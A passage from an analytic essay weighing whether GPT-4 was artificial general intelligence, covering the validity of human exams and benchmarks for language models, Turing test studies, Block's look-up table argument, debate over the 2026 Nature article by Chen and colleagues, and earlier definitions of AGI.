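The number *α* is the score of a test-taker with none of the ability, and *λ* is the number of points each extra unit of ability adds. Suppose people's scores on a law exam equal 20 + 7 × ability, while those of a machine with a huge memory for legal text equal 70 + 2 × ability. A score of 76 then means an ability of 8 in a person but only 3 in the machine. In this invented example, anyone who read the machine's score as if it were a person's would overestimate its ability, even though the score was correct.

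To check for invariance, researchers give the test to many members of both groups and compare the estimates of *α* and *λ*. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) points out that psychologists do this thoroughly even when they move a test from one group of people to another. It is harder with machines because nobody has settled what counts as the group. Thousands of language models are available online, but Sühr and colleagues note that many are variants of a few originals. The method also can't work on GPT-4 alone, because it needs many members of each group.

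Researchers have made such comparisons for personality questionnaires, which worked poorly on language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a test in which three language models tended to agree with both a statement and its opposite. Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables*, compared people with three models on two questionnaires and concluded that the questionnaires did not measure similar traits in the models. These results show that a test designed for people can fail to measure the same thing in a machine. They are weak evidence about exams, though, because exam questions have right answers, so GPT-4 couldn't have passed the bar exam by agreeing with everything.

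Makers of AI benchmarks often give little evidence of validity either. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models. About 78% of the papers defined what their benchmark was meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because experts who reviewed the same paper agreed only moderately.

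The review also has a good example of what can go wrong when researchers give a model an exam written for people. Pupils take the AIME, a mathematics competition, without a calculator, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model could do well on it and still fail on the same kinds of problem with larger numbers.

### Memory and practice

The linguist Emily Bender has argued that tests designed for humans lack construct validity when bots take them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree. They argue in part that even if GPT-4 had never seen a particular question, it had read many similar ones, so it could get by with shallower reasoning than a person would need. Martínez similarly argues that GPT-4 had learned from so much text that it could effectively take the bar exam "open-book", while people take it without books.

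The comparison with an open book is a little unfair, because GPT-4 couldn't look anything up and sometimes misremembered. Good lawyers also know a lot of law by heart, and we count this as part of their skill. But GPT-4's memory affects what we can infer from a right answer. A student who correctly applies an obscure rule about mortgages has probably spent months studying property law and learned to reason about it. GPT-4 may have read fifty explanations of that rule, so we learn less from its answer about how it would handle a kind of mortgage that nobody had written about.

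Narayanan and Kapoor also complain that professional exams, especially the bar exam, put too much weight on subject knowledge and too little on practical skills, which are hard to test in a standard way. Language models are best at knowledge, so the exam makes them look more capable than they are. Martínez adds that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general legal principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't spend their time answering multiple-choice questions.

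Most of this is true of human candidates too, and is a reason to doubt the first premise. The exam still works fairly well for people because they tend to acquire knowledge and practical skill together, over years of study. How well it works for GPT-4 depends on how closely the model's practical skill matches its knowledge.

Comparing GPT-4's scores on the two halves of the bar exam gives a rough check. It was at about the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and the 42nd on the written half. Assuming that people's scores on the two halves have a correlation of 0.7, a person with GPT-4's multiple-choice score would be expected to reach about the 71st percentile in writing, and only about one in seven such people would score as low as GPT-4 or lower. The gap between its two scores would therefore be unusual in a person but not extraordinary. Doubts about how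 its essays were graded make the comparison less certain.

Other exams suggest a bigger gap. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) tested three models, including GPT-4's successor GPT-4.1, on the exam that selects members of Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes about public contracts. The models got satisfactory scores on 50 multiple-choice questions about the law, but all three failed the practical part, in which they had to write a judgment. Karp and colleagues report a similar pattern in Brazil, where models passed the multiple-choice stage of the bar exam but legal specialists found their written work incomplete or incoherent.

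These results fit the complaint that exams overrate knowledge, but writing a judgment may be the harder part for people too. Showing that the exam works differently for machines would require knowing how often people pass the first part and fail the second.

### Whether models' scores rise and fall together

If language models that do well on one test tend to do well on others, as people do, a good exam score is at least some evidence of a model's wider ability.

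Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests covering school mathematics, reading, common sense and various kinds of knowledge. Every test correlated positively with every other, and the average correlation was 0.73, compared with about 0.45 to 0.50 in people. A single general factor accounted for 66% of the variation in scores between models, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

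Later studies found much the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounts for 75% of the variance across 156 models and ten benchmarks. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), the figure is almost 70%.

So models' scores rise and fall together, apparently even more than people's do. Part of the difference may be due to the tests. Ilić and Gignac point out that their tests were less varied than a full set of intelligence tests, with nothing on spatial ability, for example. Many of the tests also had hundreds of questions, which makes scores more reliable and so raises the correlations. When they used only the six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63.

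It is less clear what the general factor is. Among children aged 4 to 16, height correlates strongly with vocabulary because older children are taller and know more words. Language models also differ in how developed they are, and Sühr and colleagues suggest that the factor behind their scores may just be the amount of computing power used to train them, which depends on a model's size and the amount of training text.

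Ilić and Gignac's data allow a partial check, because they knew the size of most of the models. Size correlated at 0.54 with the general factor. If size affects the scores only through that factor, removing its effect would lower the average correlation between tests from 0.73 to about 0.67, so size alone explains rather little. But they had no figures for the amount or quality of the training text, which could explain much more.

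Even if computing power explains the whole general factor, models might still have a general ability. Children get better at most mental tasks as they grow up, and nobody concludes that their abilities aren't real. Ilić and Gignac leave open the more important question of whether the factor reflects intelligence or just a lot of learning, as when pupils who attend more lessons do better in every subject. Their tests can't settle this because none of them was a good measure of solving unfamiliar problems.

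A general factor also doesn't show that GPT-4 can do what people with the same scores can do. Correlations depend on differences between test-takers, so they can't reveal a weakness that all of them share. If none of the 591 models could remember anything from one day to the next, the correlations would be the same. The factor shows only that a model that did well on one written test probably did well on another.

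The pattern may not be stable either. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute finds that one factor accounted for 92% of the variance on four benchmarks among eight models from GPT-4's first year, but 64% among four models released after September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer warns that the samples are too small for firm conclusions, but it would make sense for scores to become less correlated as companies train models more heavily for particular skills.

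Such training could make MMLU scores misleading. Sühr and colleagues point out that the test has 1,763 questions on law and only 303 on chemistry. A company could raise a model's average considerably by training it on law, without making it more intelligent in general.

### Legal work with GPT-4

If the bar exam measures legal ability in GPT-4, the model should also be useful for legal work. Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, tested this in a randomised trial with 60 law students at the University of Minnesota. In the summer of 2023 the students did four tasks typical of a junior lawyer's work, some with GPT-4 and some without. They had several hours of training with it, and the graders didn't know which answers had involved GPT-4.

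| Task | Change in grade with GPT-4 (4.0 scale) | Change in time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint, which starts a lawsuit | +0.17 | −24% |
| Contract | +0.24 | −32% |
| Section of an employee handbook | +0.07 | −21% |
| Memo to a client | −0.07 | −12% |

GPT-4 made the students much faster but hardly improved their work. Someone who had read that GPT-4 beat 90% of candidates on the bar exam might have expected a bigger improvement.

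However, the corrected percentiles put GPT-4 only slightly above the average first-time candidate, so it was probably at about the same level as these students. A helper about as good as the student will let her finish sooner but won't improve her work much. On the tasks where GPT-4 was most useful, it helped the weakest students most, as you would expect of a helper of average ability. So the trial fits the exam score fairly well when the score is compared with those of first-time candidates.

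The trial doesn't show that GPT-4 could have done the work alone. The students decided what to ask it and what to keep, and they could correct its mistakes.

In an earlier experiment, Choi and Schwarcz (*AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, 2023) gave students law school exams with and without GPT-4's help. The help raised their scores on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. The study was less rigorous than the later trial, but GPT-4's own bar exam results show a similar difference between multiple-choice questions and essays.

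### Medical exams and patients

The gap between exam scores and practical use was much wider in medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems, such as a student who gets a sudden, terrible headache at the cinema, and asked them what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some could ask GPT-4o or one of two other language models. The rest used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a web search or their own knowledge.

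When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They were no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and worse at naming the condition.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 medical exam questions about the same conditions. The models usually scored above the pass mark of about 60%, but these scores were largely uncorrelated with how well people did when they used the models. In several cases a model scored over 80% on the exam, while fewer than 20% of its users got the right answer.

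The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out important information. The models made mistakes too. Two users described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and a model told one of them to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, users often failed to pick it out from the other suggestions.

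A doctor would have asked more questions. Medical students learn to interview patients in the same years that they learn the facts for their exams, so we can usually assume that someone who has passed can do both. The models had the knowledge but were not nearly as good at interviewing. This is probably the clearest case where the third premise fails.

But the study is limited as evidence about machines' abilities. None of the participants consulted a real doctor by text message, so we don't know how much better a doctor would have done. Some of the failure was also due to users ignoring good advice, which doesn't show that the models lacked knowledge. And the study didn't test the original GPT-4, although it would probably have had similar problems.

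Doctors can also have trouble using these models. Bean and colleagues cite a study of diagnosis in which doctors with a language model did only slightly better than doctors without one, and both groups did worse than the model alone. Judging the model by the results of the doctors who used it would therefore have underestimated its ability.

### When a machine fails for the wrong reason

People who doubt exam results usually worry that a machine can pass without having the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, point out that it can also have the ability and fail. They distinguish *performance*, how well a system does on a task, from *competence*, its capacity to do the task under ideal conditions. A student might pass by cheating, or know the material but panic and fail. Psychologists look for both kinds of error in people,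 but Millière and Rathkopf say that researchers who study language models look almost entirely for success without competence.

One of their examples is about grammar. Researchers can show a model the sentences "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or they can compare the probabilities the model assigns to the two sentences. Models often do better on the second test. A model that reliably gives the correct sentence a higher probability has learned the rule, even if it answers the direct question incorrectly.

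The conditions of a test can also favour people. In one study, people handled long sentences with several nested clauses better than language models did, but the people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none of these. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better.

GPT-4 had a similar problem with the ARC puzzles, where it had to read the coloured grids as rows of words. Most people would also find the puzzles much harder if they had to hear the grids read aloud.

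But this kind of defence often explains one failure by pointing to another. Taylor Webb and his colleagues found that language models were good at analogies with letters, such as working out what happens to MNO if ABC becomes ABE. Other researchers then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models are bad at. This may well save the claim that the models can reason by analogy, but it doesn't help the claim that they are generally intelligent, because a general intelligence should be able to do that counting.

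Millière and Rathkopf also criticise what they call mechanistic chauvinism, the assumption that a machine lacks an ability if it does the task differently from people. If a network has learned a method of addition that works for any numbers, it can add, even if no human adds that way.

This is a fair reply to part of the argument in AI Snake Oil, which relies on the fact that language models solve problems differently from people. The difference matters only if the machine's method fails where a person's would still work. There is some evidence of this for GPT-4, such as its much lower accuracy when adding in base 9, but that evidence comes from experiments designed to find such failures and couldn't have come from the exam scores.

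If human tests can both overrate and underrate machines, one solution is to design tests for machines, as Sühr and colleagues recommend. They point out that researchers can do things with a model that they can't do with a person. Researchers can ask the same model a question again with the answers in a different order, or train several models on the same material before a test so that none has an advantage in knowledge.

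## Whether behaviour can settle the question

A test designed for machines would still measure only what a machine does. Some philosophers think that no amount of good performance could prove a machine intelligent, because it also matters how the machine produces its answers. If they are right, GPT-4 could have got full marks on every exam without being AGI. Others reply that behaviour is also our only evidence that other people are intelligent.

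### Turing's game

The idea of judging a machine by its conversation goes back to the mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to avoid defining "think" before asking whether machines can do it. He wrote that if the answer lay in how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll could find it. He called that absurd and replaced the question with a game.

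In Turing's original test, a man and a woman answer typed questions from an interrogator in another room, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. In most modern versions, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a person, and both claim to be human.

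Turing predicted that by about 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questioning. People sometimes say that a machine therefore passes the Turing test if it fools 30% of interrogators, but *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the prediction was separate from the standard for passing.

Turing wasn't writing about *general* intelligence either. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran notes that the word "intelligence" occurs only once in Turing's paper after the title. But the interrogator in Turing's test can ask about anything from love to mathematics, so a machine that always passed would need a wide range of abilities.

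### How GPT-4 did

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, have run several Turing tests with language models. In the first, reported in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023), members of the public acted as interrogators on a website, each chatting with a single "witness", human or machine, for up to five minutes. GPT-4's success depended heavily on its prompt. Interrogators judged it human in 49.7% of games with the best prompt and 6% with the worst, though the worst was used in only 18 games.

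The second was a controlled experiment by Jones and Bergen (2024), reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. They randomly divided 500 recruits into five groups. One group played the human witnesses, and the other four questioned GPT-4, GPT-3.5, the 1960s chatbot ELIZA or a person, without knowing which. They prompted GPT-4 to act like a young person who used slang, made spelling mistakes, didn't take the game very seriously and didn't know much about maths or languages.

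In the third test, reported in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each interrogator chatted with a person and a machine side by side and then judged which was human. The models tested were newer than GPT-4. The table shows how often interrogators judged each witness to be human or, in the third test, chose it over a real person as the human.

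| Witness | Public test | Controlled test | Three-party test |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 66% | 67% | – |
| GPT-4, best prompt | 49.7% | 54% | – |
| GPT-3.5, best prompt | 20% | 50% | – |
| ELIZA | 22% | 22% | 23% |
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | – | – | 73% |
| GPT-4.5, without a character | – | – | 36% |

In the controlled test, Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if the rate at which judges took it for human was not significantly below 50%, while ELIZA's rate was. GPT-4 passed by this rule, but so did GPT-3.5. With nearly the same prompt, GPT-3.5 had reached only 14% over 28 games in the public test. The result therefore seems to depend a good deal on who the judges are and how the researchers set up the game.

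A rate of 50% is also hard to interpret when there is only one witness, because an interrogator who believes everybody is human would give every machine 100%. The results for human witnesses help correct for this. If half of the witnesses had been people and half GPT-4, these interrogators would have been right about (67 + 46) / 2 = 56.5% of the time, only slightly better than chance. With ELIZA in GPT-4's place, the figure would have been 72.5%.

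The three-party test avoids this problem because the interrogator knows that exactly one witness is a machine. It is probably also harder for the machine. Jones and Bergen report that interrogators in earlier three-party tests caught older language models more than 90% of the time. Interrogators took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, and GPT-5 59% of the time in 15-minute conversations, but these are different models from GPT-4, which passed the two-party test.

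### What the interrogators were looking for

Turing expected interrogators to ask about subjects such as chess and poetry. In the controlled test, only 13% tested the witness's knowledge or reasoning, while 36% made small talk. When interrogators explained their verdicts, 43% of their reasons concerned style, such as spelling and tone, and only 10% concerned knowledge or reasoning. Those who asked about logic or maths identified the witness correctly 78% of the time, compared with roughly 60% for interrogators overall. Jones and Bergen warn that this is only a correlation, but it suggests GPT-4 would have done worse against tougher questions.

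Ability can even count against a witness in the Turing test. In the three-party version, not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. For the same reason, GPT-4 was prompted to hide what it knew. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen concludes that the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". He adds that the models could appear human but were less good at working out how to do so themselves, which is why they needed to be given a character to play.

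ELIZA's 22% shows that some people are easy to fool, although a few interrogators in the three-party test chose ELIZA because they thought an AI would never be so rude. Critics often complain that the test rewards trickery. Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, traces this complaint to Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA, and argues that it is unfair to Turing's paper. Even if it is unfair, GPT-4's pass in a five-minute chat is good evidence that it could hold a casual conversation but weak evidence of much else.

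### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues, four San Diego professors, argued in *Nature* in February 2026 that AGI had arrived. They start from a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They rely partly on the Turing test, but say that no single test is decisive. They say we infer that other people understand something from their conversation and the problems they solve, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines in the same way.

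Philosophers call this *inference to the best explanation*. If a pupil solves ten equations that her teacher has just made up, the best explanation is that she understands algebra. Applied to machines, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. We believe that other people have general intelligence because it best explains the many things they do well.
2. The leading language models do a similar range of things well.
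3. Nothing else explains the models' performance better.
4. So the models probably have general intelligence too.

Johnson describes the three levels of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. Chen and colleagues claim that the leading models of early 2026 meet the first two. The last column applies the same levels to GPT-4.

| Level | What a system has to do | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Turing-test | read and write, and hold an adequate conversation | reached |
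| Expert | win olympiad gold, solve PhD-level problems in several fields, reason competently about creative and practical matters | mostly far below |
| Superhuman | make revolutionary scientific discoveries | not reached |

The strongest evidence that GPT-4 reaches the expert level is its score in the biology olympiad semifinal, but that was a national contest. In a maths competition several rounds below the international olympiad, it did no better than guessing. So anyone who uses this argument for GPT-4 has to rely mostly on the first level.

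Chen and colleagues say that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than the latest models provide. If a stranger on a train chats sensibly for five minutes, we assume she has general intelligence without asking for proof of exceptional achievement, such as an olympiad medal. By that standard, GPT-4 shouldn't need such proof either.

As with the bar exam, the likely answer is that a good performance by a person is a sign of many other abilities, some of which GPT-4 lacked. This objection doesn't depend on what happens inside a machine, but other critics think that this matters too.

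### A machine that looks up its answers

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that would pass any Turing test of a fixed length but have no intelligence. He asks us to imagine every conversation that two people could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because vocabulary and typing speed are limited. A large team of programmers keeps only the conversations in which the second speaker always replies sensibly. To keep the replies consistent, they might imagine what one person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would say.

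The machine stores these conversations. When the interrogator types a sentence, it finds the conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and prints the next line. When the interrogator types another sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. Its replies are always sensible, but Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster". All the cleverness came from the programmers, so if the machine makes a good joke, one of them thought of it.

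Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by using each one's moves against the other. The man's moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence that he is good at chess.

Block rules out only one way of producing good answers, and he doesn't require a machine to think as people do. He says it would be chauvinism to deny that Martians were intelligent just because their minds worked differently. He also accepts that a machine with mechanisms for learning and solving problems could have an intelligence of its own, even though people built it.

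The obvious complaint is that nobody could build the machine. Block takes an estimate of 10^30 grammatical sentences of 20 words and supposes, admittedly arbitrarily, that 10^15 of them make sense. An hour's conversation might contain 100 sentences, which gives

(10^15)^100 = 10^1500 conversations,

far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that this doesn't matter. If intelligence simply *were* the capacity to give sensible replies, an unintelligent machine with that capacity would be a contradiction, like a married bachelor. We can describe one without contradiction, so intelligence must be something more.

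This seems right as a point about the concept, since a good record doesn't guarantee intelligence. But Chen and colleagues only need to claim that intelligence is the best explanation of a good record, even if other explanations are imaginable.

### Whether GPT-4 could have worked like that

GPT-4 was certainly not a complete look-up table. It could carry on a conversation for dozens of remarks, and on Block's figures a table covering just two remarks by the interrogator would need 10^15 × 10^15 = 10^30 entries, more than all the computers in the world could store.

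A smaller table could store answers to just the questions people are likely to ask. GPT-4 had memorised some programming problems, so retrieval explains part of its record, but it can't explain answers to questions that were new. When Wu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to add four-digit numbers in base 9, it got 15% right. There are about 34 million such sums, and hardly anybody has ever written one down. A machine that only retrieved stored answers or guessed would have scored close to zero.

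GPT-4's errors are also evidence of how it did the sums. It got 39% of the two-digit sums right. If it worked through each sum one digit at a time and got each step right 62% of the time, it would get about 0.62² = 38% of two-digit sums and 0.62⁴ = 15% of four-digit sums right, which almost exactly matches the actual results. Two figures aren't enough to prove that it worked this way, but they fit an unreliable general method much better than a lookup table.

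The serious alternative to intelligence is therefore something between intelligence and a look-up table, a system that has absorbed a vast number of patterns and blends them into plausible answers. In comments on Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, some people with a background in machine learning describe language models this way, saying they can interpolate, filling gaps between examples they have seen, but can't extrapolate beyond them. Another commenter replies that the distinction is hard to apply to text, because a prompt can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new one lies outside the examples in some respect. Blending patterns may also be a large part of what people do when they think.

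### Why a machine's origin matters

The philosopher Tim Maudlin used the look-up table argument against Chen and colleagues on the day their article appeared. Chen and colleagues think we are biased in favour of humans if we accept behaviour as evidence from people but not from machines. Maudlin replies on Daily Nous that where an answer came from is part of the evidence.

He gives the example of fruit in a grocery shop. Normally a quick look is enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree. But if you learned that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, and that the shop might stock it, a quick look would no longer be enough, and wanting more evidence wouldn't be prejudice against the apple. Similarly, we know that other people have brains like ours and grew up as we did, while engineers built GPT-4 and trained it on human writing.

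A rule from probability theory shows how this works:

odds afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance of the behaviour if intelligent ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that you put the odds that a new machine is generally intelligent at 1 to 100, and that you think an intelligent machine is 20 times as likely as an unintelligent one to chat well. After a good chat, the odds are 1 to 5. Now suppose you learn that its makers trained it to imitate human conversation. An unintelligent machine trained that way might well chat convincingly too, so perhaps an intelligent machine is only twice as likely to chat well, and the odds after the same chat are only 1 to 50. The odds differ because you know more about how the machine was trained.

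Maudlin is surely right about this, and it weakens the case from GPT-4's Turing test in particular, because the model's training favoured humanlike text. By the same rule, though, further evidence can raise the odds again. If the machine passes two unrelated tests on new problems, and an intelligent machine is ten times as likely as an unintelligent one to pass each, the odds that it is intelligent rise from 1:50 to 2:1.

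Maudlin doesn't accept that. When another commenter asked whether very good results alone could ever persuade him, he said no, because the look-up table shows that an unintelligent system can produce the same output. But the example doesn't support that conclusion. The table would produce perfect answers, but the chance that anyone has built one is practically zero, so it is never a good explanation of a real machine's answers. Maudlin adds that language models show an unintelligent system can produce fairly good output without being larger than the universe. This assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the question in dispute.

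### Two replies in *Nature*

*Nature* also published replies to the article. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply, that similar behaviour can come from very different processes. Pigeons can learn to pick out photographs with people in them, even ones they have never seen, but nobody concludes that pigeons reason flexibly about people.

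In one study, people and language models rated how reliable news sources were. The two groups often gave the same ratings, but when the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to withhold judgement or say they were unsure, while the models gave confident answers.

This difference is real and matters to anyone who relies on a model's judgement, but the researchers found it by looking at behaviour. They compared how people and models responded to uncertainty, as well as their final ratings. The finding therefore supports testing more kinds of behaviour more strongly than it supports the view that behaviour can't settle the question. Most of what Quattrociocchi and colleagues say AGI requires, such as coping reliably with new situations, can also be tested through behaviour. We know from GPT-4's answers that it coped badly with new situations.

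Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, argues that only the human mind is a black box, whereas Chen and colleagues treat both people and language models as black boxes and compare their outputs. According to Vannacci, we attribute intelligence to people because we have no other explanation for what they do, but we can explain a language model's behaviour without mentioning intelligence because engineers built it to predict the next token.

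"It predicts the next token" describes GPT-4's task but doesn't explain how GPT-4 does it. A model could predict what follows "45 + 27 in base 9 is" by recalling the answer, guessing, or doing the sum. Vannacci concedes that it is hard to retrace a model's steps, and Leon Bergen told Johnson that nobody has a detailed account of how the models' abilities emerged.

### What would satisfy the critics

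Vannacci says that evidence would establish AGI only if it showed that the known mechanism can't fully account for the system's cognitive behaviour. No machine could meet this standard, because a computer's workings account for everything it does. By the same standard, if neuroscientists one day explained everything the brain does, we would have to conclude that nobody had ever been intelligent.

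Maudlin requires a system to do something "appropriately similar" to what we do, but he admits that we don't know how we do it, so for now nobody can check whether a system meets his standard. Block says his machine lacks the "richness" of processing that intelligence requires. He suggests that this richness may have to do with general principles of learning and problem solving, and wishes he could say more. That was enough for his argument, which needed only one machine that clearly lacked the richness, but it doesn't help much with GPT-4, which is not a clear case.

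Someone on Leiter Reports asked the sceptics what would convince them. One answer was a machine that reliably handled every detail of every non-manual job and social interaction, which is a demanding standard but still a behavioural one.

Block's hint about general principles could be developed into a suitable test, because a network that has learned a method that works for new cases, and uses it, is doing more than retrieving answers. Researchers can look for such methods by changing the activity inside a network and seeing how its answers change. Cameron Buckner, a philosopher who studies neural networks, says on Daily Nous that this kind of work already supports attributing algorithm-like processing to language models. But it requires access to the inside of the model, and OpenAI let outsiders see only GPT-4's answers, so most of the evidence we have about GPT-4 is its behaviour. That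 behaviour suggests that GPT-4 had some general methods, but that they often went wrong.

### Goals and bodies

Some critics think that GPT-4 lacked autonomy, which they consider more basic than the right kind of processing. It had no goals of its own and did nothing until somebody typed a prompt. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence doesn't require autonomy. They compare a language model to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions accurately but only when asked.

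A commenter on Leiter Reports argues that judging by behaviour doesn't work for *general* intelligence. In a really new situation nobody has said what the task is, so a general intelligence has to decide what is worth doing. If the user always decides, the general intelligence belongs to the user, and the model is only a very versatile tool.

This argument has some merit, but it treats two kinds of goal as one. An interpreter who takes whatever jobs her agency sends is using her own intelligence, even though she didn't choose the work. But she must be able to set smaller goals along the way, such as finding out what an unfamiliar term means before the meeting starts. GPT-4 was also poor at this. It planned badly and usually failed at tasks that would take a skilled person more than a few minutes. That counts against it on most definitions of AGI, while its lack of ambitions counts against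 it only on those that require autonomy, such as OpenAI's.

GPT-4 also had no body. Chen and colleagues say that we would call an alien intelligent even if we knew it only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations didn't make him less intelligent. Will Conner objects on Daily Nous that Hawking did have a body, and that a body matters because a general intelligence must respond to feedback from its surroundings. Responding to feedback seems a better requirement than having a body. GPT-4 could do this only to a limited extent, when a user or a program told it what had happened.

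Learning only from text can also leave gaps. The legal philosopher Brian Leiter, who runs Leiter Reports, says that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Judges sometimes have political or practical reasons that they leave out of their written opinions, and the models have only the opinions to learn from. Another commenter answers that this makes the models ignorant rather than unintelligent. That seems right, since a brilliant student who had only read the opinions would make the same mistake. But the student could learn about the unwritten reasons by working for a judge for a year, which GPT-4 could not do.

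## What history adds to the question

GPT-4's behaviour provides mixed evidence, and people on both sides have looked to history for stronger evidence. Some say that anyone before 2020 would have called GPT-4 AGI, and that critics raised the standard once a machine had met it. Others predict that later generations will recognise models like GPT-4 as the first AGI. Sceptics reply that people also thought chess required general intelligence, but a machine without general intelligence went on to beat the world champion.

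### Standards from before GPT-4

People who complain about raised standards claim both that GPT-4 met the old standard and that people then changed it because they disliked the result. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig suggest some motives, such as wanting humans to be special, just as people once wanted the Earth to be the centre of the universe. They may be right about some critics, but a critic's motives aren't evidence of whether GPT-4 met the old standard. To judge that, we need standards that people wrote down before they knew what GPT-4 could do.

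The researchers who met at Dartmouth College in the summer of 1956, when the field of artificial intelligence was beginning, hoped to make machines use language, form abstractions, solve problems that only people could then solve, and improve themselves. GPT-4 used language very well and solved many such problems. Its results on the ARC puzzles suggest that it was poor at working out new abstractions, and it could not improve itself.

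In 2005 Nils Nilsson, an early leader in AI, wrote that human-level AI would "necessarily imply" that machines could do most of the tasks people do for pay. *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel, Goertzel and colleagues, 2012) quotes this as an example of a practical goal for AGI. In his lecture slides, Nilsson calls it the "employment" test and lists jobs such as receptionist, computer programmer, hotel cleaner and roofer's helper. GPT-4 could do parts of the first two but no part of the other two. Nilsson also wanted a single system that people could teach to do any of thousands of jobs, much as they train a new employee, and GPT-4 could not retain such training.

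In July 2022, Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence* described a much weaker version, in which a machine only has to do one economically important job. An automatic telephone exchange would pass that test, since it does the work of human operators, so the test can't be one of general intelligence.

Adams and colleagues also give 12 requirements for an AGI, adapted from earlier work. GPT-4 clearly met some of them, such as taking on new tasks without reprogramming and using a large and varied body of knowledge. But it didn't meet the requirement for "incremental, online learning", which means learning bit by bit while in use. The list was published 11 years before GPT-4, which counts against some people's suspicion that critics began to insist on lasting learning only after language models had mastered everything else.

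Goertzel's test is for a machine to enrol at a university, take the same classes as the students and earn a degree. Wikipedia has since added that language models can pass degree-level exams without attending the classes. The classes are presumably there to test whether the machine can learn what the lecturers teach, and passing the exams without them doesn't show that, though in a person it would be even more impressive than attending. GPT-4's training would have covered much of the first-year material before term started, and attending the classes would have added nothing to what it had learned.

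### The Metaculus question

Anthony (2020), a user of the forecasting website Metaculus, asked there on 18 January 2020 when the first AGI would appear. An early version of the question, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, lists four conditions that a single system has to meet. Anthony thought a typical college-educated person could easily meet them all.

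| Condition | How GPT-4 did |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test like the one for the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest | passed a five-minute test with one witness at a time |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | 87.5% on one large set |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT maths, working only from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data | about the 89th percentile, but probably not under these conditions |
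| Explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | could not do it |

A Winograd schema is a sentence with a pronoun that is easy to interpret only if you know something about the world. In "The van couldn't get under the bridge because it was too low", the word "it" refers to the bridge. If you change "low" to "tall", it refers to the van. The 87.5% is OpenAI's own figure for a set called WinoGrande.

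GPT-4's SAT score was high enough, but OpenAI gave it the questions as text, with images only where a question had them. SAT papers are also widely available online, so its training data almost certainly included more than ten.

GPT-4 would have failed at the video game. A player has to work out from the screen which objects are keys and which are traps, and remember what worked. Even at one picture per second, 100 hours of play comes to 360,000 pictures, and the standard GPT-4 could take in only about 8,000 tokens at once.

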